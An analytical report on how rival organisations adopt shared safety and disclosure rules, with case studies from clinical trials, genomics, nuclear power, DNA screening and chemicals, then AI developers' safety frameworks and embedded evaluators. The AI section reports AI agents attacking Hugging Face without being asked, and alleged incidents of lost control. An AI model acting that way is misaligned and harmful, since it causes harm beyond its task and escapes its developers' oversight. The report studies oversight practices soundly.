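An assurance contract that required all nine signatures would solve the problem if a court could enforce it. Without a court, the makers' threat to let the agreement lapse if one of them left is hard to believe, because the other eight would get 33 each by carrying on and only 8.5 each by giving up.

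Agreements can grow larger if outsiders lose something by staying out. A retailer could keep a group of four together by refusing to stock outsiders' helmets, if a maker that left would lose more than 1.5 as a result. To keep all nine together, that loss would have to exceed 24. Rivalry makes agreement harder because outsiders benefit from the research and can also undercut the companies that pay for it.

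Han and colleagues add penalties for members instead. In their model of a race between two AI developers, each can offer to commit to safe conduct, and the commitment takes effect only if both do. A sanction then slows down any developer that commits but acts unsafely, and doesn't apply to developers that never committed. They find that this produces good outcomes across the short races they study. It also leaves developers free to take risks when the danger is low, whereas punishing all risky conduct would discourage some risks that benefit everyone. But developers still have to want to commit. In an earlier version of the model with more participants, safe conduct no longer prevailed on its own even when the risk was high.

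### How silence can give a company away

Competition can also spread a practice without any agreement. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate papers in 1981. If buyers know that sellers have information about their products, they should assume that a seller who keeps quiet has something to hide. Sellers with good news will therefore reveal it, which makes the others' silence look worse.

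Suppose five helmet makers have crash-test results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers pay more for higher results, and they assume each silent maker has the average result of all silent makers. At first nobody has published, so buyers assume a 3. The makers with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. The average among the silent makers is now 2, so the maker with a 3 publishes. The average then falls to 1.5, so the maker with a 2 publishes as well. The maker with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can now infer its result from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

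This resembles Granovetter's riot, since maker 3 has no reason to publish until makers 4 and 5 have. But each maker publishes because its competitors' results have changed what buyers think of its silence. This does not require a norm, because no maker has to think publication is a duty or want to match the others.

A helmet company that refuses to publish alone therefore seems to be making a mistake. If its results are better than those of the average silent maker, it should publish. In practice, though, it may be right to keep quiet, because unravelling depends on conditions that often fail:

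- *Publishing is free.* If it costs the equivalent of 0.75 points, maker 2 would gain only 0.5 by publishing, so it stays silent.
- *Buyers know that the maker has results.* Suppose that half of the makers at each level of quality have never tested their helmets, and buyers cannot tell which. Makers 5, 4 and 3 publish if they have results. The rest look like a 2.57 on average, so makers 1 and 2 can hide among the untested. A maker that expects a poor result then has a reason not to test at all.
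- *Buyers can trust what makers publish.* If makers can invent results or publish only their best ones, a high score means little.
- *Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.* If they go on assuming that silent makers are average, only makers 5 and 4 gain by publishing.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the last condition in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory experiment, one person saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second person then guessed the number. The first earned more if the guess was higher, and the second if it was more accurate. Revealing the number cost nothing, lying was impossible, and both knew that the first person had seen it. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should have revealed it.

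People revealed high numbers but often kept low ones to themselves. This was sensible because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. On average, the people with the numbers correctly predicted these overestimates. Guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round.

People who buy helmets rarely get such feedback. Most never have a serious crash, and those who do cannot tell how another helmet would have performed. Buyers may also not notice when a maker has published no test results. A magazine could point this out by listing all nine makers and printing "no results supplied" next to those that published none.

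## How have rival organisations adopted evaluation and disclosure?

A drug company used to be able to test a drug in ten trials and publish only the two that went well, so doctors never heard of the other eight. Leading medical journals now expect researchers to enter a trial in a public register before it begins, so anyone who checks the register can see if the results never appear.

Rivals have agreed on comparable rules in genetics, nuclear power, gene synthesis and the chemical industry, with very different results.

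### Eleven journals and one deadline

A 1997 US law set up a public register of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov. The law covered only trials of experimental treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, and registration was otherwise voluntary, according to Public Citizen's *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases*. Drug companies and researchers were reluctant to register more trials than the law required. They feared that registration would be a burden and stifle competition, according to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008).

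On 8 September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) that all eleven member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register older ones. Every member journal published the statement at the same time.

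The editors adopted the rule without waiting for other journals to agree. "We speak only for ourselves," they wrote, though they encouraged others to follow. But each of the eleven journals could count on the other ten. A journal that had made the rule alone might have lost good papers to its competitors without changing much, because sponsors could have sent their unregistered trials elsewhere. With all eleven refusing unregistered trials, the sponsor of one would probably have to settle for a less prestigious journal. Because a company has to register before the first patient enrols, often years before it knows the result or where it will want to publish, it has to register any trial it might later want to publish in *The Lancet*.

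*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose 73 per cent, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. By 2007 there were more than 40,000.

The entries also became more informative. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, had complained that some drug companies were entering phrases such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, although US law required it. The editors said they would treat such entries as inadequate. Between May and October, the share of company trials with a vague name fell from 10 to 2 per cent. However, companies left the trial's main outcome blank in 24 per cent of the records they added in that period. Without it, readers can't tell whether the researchers later switched to a more flattering outcome.

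The journals were not the only source of pressure. The public was angry about two drugs, Vioxx and Paxil, the World Health Organization supported registration, and Congress was considering a wider law. BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) reported that the drug industry was also about to launch its own database. But the journals' deadline clearly affected registrations. In Japan, *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that registrations peaked around September 2005, when only the journals' rule had a deadline, and then stayed below 40 a month for more than two years. The fall suggests that part of the rise came from researchers registering older trials in time for the deadline, and that many did not yet routinely register trials.

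Not every journal followed the rule that trials must be registered. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28 per cent of the trials published in ten leading journals were unregistered. *Endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration across urological medical journals* found that 37 of 92 urology journals required registration, 27 recommended it and 28 did not mention it. *Clinical trial registration and CONSORT adherence in obstetrics and gynecology journals* found that 36 of 51 English-language journals required it, but only one of eight Chinese-language journals did. Researchers who publish in Chinese may belong to a different reference network, in which a rule made by *The Lancet* and similar journals matters less.

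Registration also does not oblige anyone to report a trial's results. Around 2007, ClinicalTrials.gov held none. Public Citizen uses the diabetes drug Avandia to show what doctors can miss without them. Researchers analysed results that its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had put in a separate database, and discovered that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks.

### The genome project's show of hands

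The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort by laboratories in six countries to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Many geneticists at the time guarded their data, because the first to find a disease gene could win fame and perhaps a patent. From 1992, the project's US funders required laboratories to release data within six months.

By 1995, two biologists, John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States, were already encouraging laboratories in their circle to release new sequences every day. They had worked together on the DNA of a small worm, whose researchers had a tradition of sharing. In February 1996, at a meeting of about 50 scientists and administrators in Bermuda, they proposed that the whole project do the same. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes what happened next.

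Some delegates objected that they needed time to catch errors, and one said that colleagues were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Sulston nevertheless wrote on a whiteboard that laboratories should release assembled stretches of at least 1,000 letters, preferably daily, and send finished sequences to the public databases at once. The participants voted by a show of hands, and the official accounts called the result unanimous. The geneticist Maynard Olson, who had boycotted the meeting, doubted that even a majority had been in favour. A public vote in front of the two most influential people in the room may have created a false impression of agreement, as discussions of a norm sometimes do.

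The vote was also not binding. Delegates voted as individuals, and many had no authority to commit their institutions. Funders enforced rapid release instead. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing, and both made rapid release a condition of their grants in 1996. US law prevented the NIH from forbidding patents outright, so the agency announced that it would watch for grantees who tried to patent large blocks of raw sequence.

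Laboratories also had a selfish reason to release data. To avoid duplicating work, they used a shared index to claim the stretches of DNA they planned to sequence. From 1997, a laboratory could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before, so releasing more data let it claim more.

In the United States, an inventor could still apply for a patent up to a year after the sequence became public, but in many other countries publication ruled a patent out, so those countries had more to lose from early release. Germany's research ministry allowed scientists in its laboratories to keep data confidential for up to six months, and had promised a group of companies three months of privileged access after that. Delegates at the second Bermuda meeting, in 1997, protested that this could endanger early release in other countries and lead to duplicate sequencing. In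 March, two senior US officials wrote to the ministry that if the restrictions continued, Germany would not in fact be taking part in the project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish at once. The ministry informally suspended the companies' privileges that month.

By 1998, the main funders in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan at least officially allowed daily data release, and China accepted it as a condition of joining in 1999. Practice changed less than policy. Some laboratories were still releasing data only every three months in 1997, and Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that few NIH grantees released it daily. Still, rapid release before publication became normal in the project.

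The drug company Merck had started giving data away before the meeting, without waiting for its competitors. In 1994, it announced that it would pay Waterston's laboratory to publish fragments of human genes within 48 hours, and by August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck was worried that other companies would obtain broad patents on such fragments and obstruct drug development, and publication made these patents harder to get. Its preference for disclosure was therefore unconditional, and its rivals' secrecy strengthened it.

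### Utilities that inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US nuclear utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work within a year. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* reported at the time that INPO had an annual budget of $11 million and would set safety criteria, train operators and inspect every participating plant once a year.

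An accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them, and it could also cost the other utilities money. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the government regulator, points out that the utilities in effect insured one another under the Price-Anderson Act. Suppose fifty equally risky plants, each with a different owner, share the cost of any accident equally. For each owner, 98 per cent of the expected cost comes from accidents at other owners' plants. Each owner therefore has good reason to let inspectors into its own plant if that is what it takes to have them inspect the other 49.

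The title of Rees's history of nuclear safety after the accident, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this situation well. Rees regards the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

Some of INPO's inspectors had run plants themselves, and its reviews gave utilities' chief executives a reason to care about their standing with one another. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), one executive said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." Another, who had long watched INPO at work, said that chief executives had to answer to their peers for their decisions and results.

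Insurers and the regulator gave this peer pressure more force. From the beginning, INPO's founders planned to require utilities to follow its recommendations to be eligible for an insurance arrangement. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would now find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO could also go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had the power to close a plant. By the time King and Lenox (2000) described INPO's methods in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC inspected, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

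Critics doubted that the NRC would use its powers. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If he was right, the utilities had less reason to fear the regulator, despite its formal powers. Their fear of one another's accidents may have mattered more, or they may have run INPO well partly to keep the regulator away.

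It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants. It inspected every US plant, so there are no uninspected plants to compare them with, and the accident itself would also have made operators more careful. Wolak and Taylor, comparing nuclear power with finance, credit INPO's monitoring and incentives with part of the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk.

### Screening orders for dangerous DNA

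Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, then post it to the customer. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that a reporter for *The Guardian* had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat in 2006. A segment is generally harmless alone, but a skilled person might use such pieces to reconstruct a virus.

Many suppliers had already begun to check orders by then. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA*, their methods varied, and a few companies refused to screen at all. Seven suppliers formed a consortium in the summer of 2006 to make their practices more consistent. The US government's biosecurity advisers recommended uniform screening that December.

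Two groups published rules in November 2009. Five companies in a mainly German trade association presented a code of conduct on 3 November. Sixteen days later, five others formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common protocol for checking customers and the sequences they ordered. IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put the members' combined share of the world's capacity at about 80 per cent. Three of these members had belonged to the consortium of 2006. The US government issued its own recommendations in 2010.

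The companies estimated their share of capacity themselves, and the figure probably makes the protocol sound more effective than it was. Someone trying to obtain a dangerous sequence would look for a supplier that didn't screen, so covering 80 per cent of the market does not mean stopping 80 per cent of dangerous orders. Such coverage helps most if the remaining suppliers are hard to find, can't make long sequences, or refuse dangerous orders for their own reasons.

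Companies that do not screen orders can also make it harder for others to keep screening. If checking an order costs $2, that is 2 per cent of a $100 price, but 10 per cent once competition has brought the price down to $20. JCVI, a genetics research institute, warned that screening would take up a growing share of the price as DNA became cheaper, and that US companies would find it increasingly burdensome to follow the government's guidance while some foreign competitors might ignore it. Customers could also bypass the suppliers by assembling genes from short pieces or buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA.

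IGSC updated its protocol in 2017. Delivery has become very fast since the first agreement. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that customers in many parts of the world can receive short pieces of DNA within 24 hours and gene-length ones in about a week. It treats screening as a system that still needs strengthening. Attempts at misuse are presumably rare and secret, so counting them would not show how well screening works. Ordering disguised dangerous sequences from every supplier and recording which suppliers send them would be a better test.

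### A code without penalties

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The scandal also hurt other chemical companies, because the public rarely distinguished between them. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Webb's *Voluntary Codes* quotes the head of the Canadian producers' association, who feared that if a paint company did something wrong, "we will all be tarred by the same brush".

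The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. All of its members, about 180 companies that made most of the industry's output, had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste, for example, but didn't set an amount. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by 2000. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law often limits how far rivals can punish one another.

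*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses several ways such a programme can fail. Suppose nine helmet makers put the same safety badge on their products and nobody checks who deserves it. The maker of the worst helmets gains most from the badge, so it is keen to join, and once it has joined it has no reason to improve. If the badge makes buyers trust helmets in general, makers outside the scheme also benefit without doing anything. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994) had already identified such problems in Responsible Care.

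King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of these companies were members of the programme in 1990 and about 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

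The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, as one would expect if they had the most reputation to protect. They also polluted more than similar companies. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. When King and Lenox looked only at how each company changed after joining or leaving, they found no significant effect, but this is weak evidence because few companies joined or left. Neither result suggests that membership made companies cleaner.

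Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Members improved at the same pace after 1990 as before, while non-members improved faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. An association that looked only at its own members could easily have credited its programme with the improvement.

Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, and so looked dirtier in 1990 than they were. They may have done better on things the study did not measure, such as preparing for accidents. When King and Lenox published their study, the programme was moving towards outside verification, which they hoped would separate clean members from dirty ones and make penalties possible. Their data end in 1996, before this change could have had an effect.

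### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Who moved first | How many acted together | What depended on others | Who enforced it | What measurably changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration (2004) | Eleven journals, on one day | Eleven | No stated condition | Each journal's editors | Registrations rose 73% in under five months |
| Genome data (1996) | Two biologists already sharing daily | About 50 delegates; two main funders | A country's place in the project | Funders, through grants | Official limit fell from six months to about a day; practice was slower |
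| Nuclear reviews (1979–80) | The utilities, after an accident | All US nuclear utilities | Shared accident costs | Peers and insurers, with the regulator behind them | Every plant inspected; effect on safety uncertain |
| DNA screening (2009) | Suppliers that already screened | Five, with about 80% of capacity | No stated condition | The companies themselves | Common protocol; effect on misuse unknown |
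| Responsible Care (1989) | The trade association | About 180 | Membership of the association | The association, without expulsions | Members' emissions fell no faster than others' |

None of these groups used an assurance contract, in which a promise takes effect once enough others have made it. The eleven journals came closest to a simultaneous switch, but their policy didn't depend on any other journal joining. In genetics and gene synthesis, some trendsetters had adopted the practice years before the agreement. The agreements extended these practices and made them more uniform.

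### Shared expectations or outside pressure?

Responsible Care is the best evidence that expectations alone are not enough to make competitors follow a norm. Its members had a written code, a shared interest in their reputation and a hostile public. The association also held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could identify and embarrass the laggards. But a company that did little faced no definite penalty. In contrast, a drug company that ignored the journals' rules could not publish in them, a laboratory that hoarded data could lose its grant, and a utility that ignored INPO risked its insurance.

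The history of trial registration supports the same conclusion. Registrations surged only when journals attached a consequence to not registering. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, calls to deal with unpublished and selectively reported trials have been growing for almost 40 years, so they began about two decades before the journals acted. Deborah Zarin, who led the count of registrations, says in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that experts had been asking for registries for a long time.

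King and Lenox conclude that rivals who regulate themselves may need "informed outsiders" who can check what each company does and penalise it. INPO had such help, but Responsible Care did not. The two also differed in other ways. There were fewer nuclear utilities, which should make agreement easier, as in small groups generally. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, adds that utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. A chemical company that let a competitor's engineers into its plant would have taken a much greater risk. With only two industries to compare, we can't tell how much of INPO's apparent success came from outside penalties and how much from the lack of competition.

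Outside pressure can also work by changing what rivals expect of one another. Once a laboratory knows that others will lose their grants if they hoard data, it can share its own with less fear of being exploited. The dispute with Germany suggests that expectations did matter to the genome project. Delegates feared that one exception would endanger release elsewhere, which makes sense only if they thought other countries' willingness to share depended on others sharing too. We cannot separate the two explanations using the historical record, because we do not know whether the Wellcome Trust would have kept its rule if the NIH had refused to adopt one, or whether ten journals would have gone ahead without the eleventh.

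In both disclosure cases, the organisations that made the rule did not have to reveal anything themselves. Journals imposed registration on drug companies and researchers, and funders imposed data release on laboratories. Journal editors lost only an occasional paper, while drug companies had to reveal their research plans. The members of Responsible Care, by contrast, made rules for themselves and would have had to pay for every improvement. This may explain the difference in results just as well as the theory of penalties does. It also suggests that competitors that cannot agree on disclosure might still adopt it if a few organisations they all depend on agree to require it.

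These five cases are famous, so they cannot show how often such efforts succeed. Historians and economists write about agreements that lasted, or about large failures such as Responsible Care. They seldom hear of competitors who discussed a common rule and then dropped it. Even the seven-company gene-synthesis consortium of 2006 might have been forgotten if three of its members had not helped to found another one three years later.

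## How far do AI developers tie their practices to one another's?

Before an AI company releases a new model, it can test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Testers ask the model for harmful instructions, disguise or repeat their requests, and watch what it does when it can run other software. The company can also publish the results and let outsiders check them. But tests take time, publication can embarrass the company or help its competitors, and an outsider may find a reason to delay a profitable product. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that companies still do much of the testing themselves.

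Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before the public sees it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. Tests of a finished model would have come much too late to catch this. *Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company, can examine a model while the company is still training it.

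### From one framework to thirteen

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and says it was the first policy of its kind. In such a *safety framework*, a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will require if a model has them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published one later that year, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024.

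A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to Anthropic, more than 16 had made the commitment by the Paris summit. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 organisations that had published a framework by October 2025, so at least four companies were more than seven months late.

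Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025. Their shared deadline probably mattered, as the journals' deadline did for clinical trials, although the companies faced no penalty for missing it. The timing doesn't show that any of them was waiting for the others, because companies with the same deadline might well publish in the same month.

A published framework shows only what a company intends to do. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine the most capable models they were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that such models act against their developers' wishes. METR (2026) also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, on whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and expected Anthropic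 to revise the public version. So four competitors had already given outsiders access before anyone pledged to embed outsiders. But the companies took part voluntarily, and we can't learn from the reviews how well companies that didn't take part follow their own rules.

### What if a competitor is less careful?

Several companies have reserved the right to consider competitors' models when deciding how careful to be. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found an explicit or implied comparison of this kind in at least six of the 13 frameworks.

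| Company | When it appeared | What the company wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a disaster would not occur without that particular model |
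| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to publicly available research and tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a dangerous model without comparable ones |

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a much narrower exception, which applied only in an extreme emergency and only after consulting governments. The broader comparison then appeared in all six frameworks within about six months. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording is the weakest, since neither mentions lowering safeguards and Amazon's doesn't mention competitors' models.

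Google DeepMind came closest to stating a conditional preference. In February 2025, it wrote that adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed this sentence in September 2025, but the new version still allows the company to adjust its security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

The companies have a reasonable argument for these clauses. Suppose a competitor has released a model that will tell anyone how to make a dangerous virus. If Anthropic's model is no better at this, refusing to answer stops few attackers but may still obstruct honest researchers. Anthropic wrote that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to act. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some safeguards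 do society little good unless all the relevant companies adopt them.

OpenAI set itself stricter conditions. To relax its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that the competitor lacks comparable ones, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support this claim. None of the companies gives the disadvantage of being more careful than its competitors as a reason for tying its practices to theirs, though Williams and colleagues think this may worry them too.

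Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably tell when the argument applies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Judging a competitor's model is harder still, because many of its safeguards are secret. Even if a company judges correctly, an attacker might not know about the competitor's model, or might get more help from two models together than from either alone. With accidents, such as dangerous health advice, a second careless company exposes more people. If two companies each have 100 million users and careless models harm one user in a million, the number of people harmed rises from 100 to 200 when the second company becomes careless too.

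The clauses could also lower standards across the industry, suddenly or gradually. Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording, one careless competitor is enough to let the company relax its own standards. If nine helmet makers could all relax their tests as soon as any competitor did, a single careless maker would free the other eight to relax theirs. One or two careless makers would not have this effect if each maker had to wait until three others had relaxed their tests. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the careless competitor limits how far it can lower its standards at once, but it could lower them again if that competitor became even more careless.

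Gradual erosion can happen without a careless competitor if each company accepts a small increase in risk. If ten companies each accept a 1 per cent chance of losing control of a model, each may reasonably call its own contribution small. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 9.6 per cent.

Williams and colleagues give no example of a company that has used its clause. A company may have selfish reasons not to, since it could lose the public's trust. If somebody is hurt after it drops a safeguard it once considered necessary, it will also struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

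The clauses depend on what other developers do, not on what those developers think others should do, so they fit the first half of Bicchieri's definition of a social norm better than the second. But a company that cared only about reducing harm could have written them as easily as one that cared only about profit, because both would want to know whether a safeguard still achieved anything.

### A pause that depends on a lead

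Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

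Suppose Anthropic needs to pause for four months to improve its safeguards. With a six-month lead, it would still be ahead when it resumed. With a two-month lead, it would resume two months behind, and a company that did not pause may have the most capable model.

Amodei gives reasons for caring about this in his later writings. He argues that a leading company has more influence in moving others towards safer practices, and that if careful companies don't build the technology, authoritarian states may build it first. Both arguments are about what is good for the world, but they support much the same policy as a wish to keep customers would.

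Anthropic's new rule works badly when companies are tied. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, two tied companies that are somewhat ahead of safety research each do best to pause if they expect the other to pause. If both followed Anthropic's rule, neither would pause, because neither has a lead. A company that is unsure of its position can also always decide that its lead isn't significant.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, mentions another pledge by Anthropic, to slow down only if every rival did too. The blogger remarked in June 2026 that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse. Such a pledge is like an assurance contract that takes effect only if everyone signs.

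### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic made a commitment that did not depend on its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow down so that safety research can keep up. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build new AI. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to its work.
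2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and called on governments to require the same of other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also spoke in favour of embedded evaluators or the whole plan.

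Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted all leading developers to embed several evaluator organisations with different expertise. They also wanted these evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

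Anthropic began first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early discussions with others.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR would examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and could set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's staff would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's findings were mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought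 looked much like contract work.

The next table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Apollo's come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its statements quoted by Mowshowitz, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
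|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Only for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only with staff OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company may withhold | Mainly customer data, exchanges with lawyers and model designs | Information it considers too sensitive or too difficult to provide |
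| Publication | No veto, and cuts only in categories fixed in advance | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI may ask for cuts to the evidence |

Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

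Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

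In October, OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes the company's explanation that the three had violated its rules on sensitive information.

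By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have been the only developers with embedded evaluators in place or under contract. Google and Meta had taken part in METR's exercise earlier in the year. Hassabis, Musk and Nadella had supported embedding evaluators, but their companies had not visibly done so.

### Why did OpenAI match the pledge?

Altman's response may reflect a conditional preference, but it does not prove one. OpenAI had not offered evaluators such access before, and it did so within hours of its main rival. However, the attack on Hugging Face had made OpenAI's safety a public issue, and refusing would have looked bad whatever the company thought of the idea. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general was suing OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, alleging 80 incidents in which it had lost control of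 its systems.

Competition for staff may also have mattered. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. He calls the result a "race to the top". A company that copies a practice for this reason is responding to engineers, regardless of what its rivals think it should do.

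OpenAI's terms are better evidence of its motives than the speed of its reply. If it had mainly been waiting for Anthropic to open up, it could have offered similar access, since Anthropic's terms had been public for a month. Instead it gave Apollo fewer things to examine and fewer people to talk to. OpenAI may want the credit for having evaluators while revealing less to them, or it may be cautious about letting outsiders see its most valuable secrets. We will know more when the first assignments end and OpenAI decides whether to widen access.

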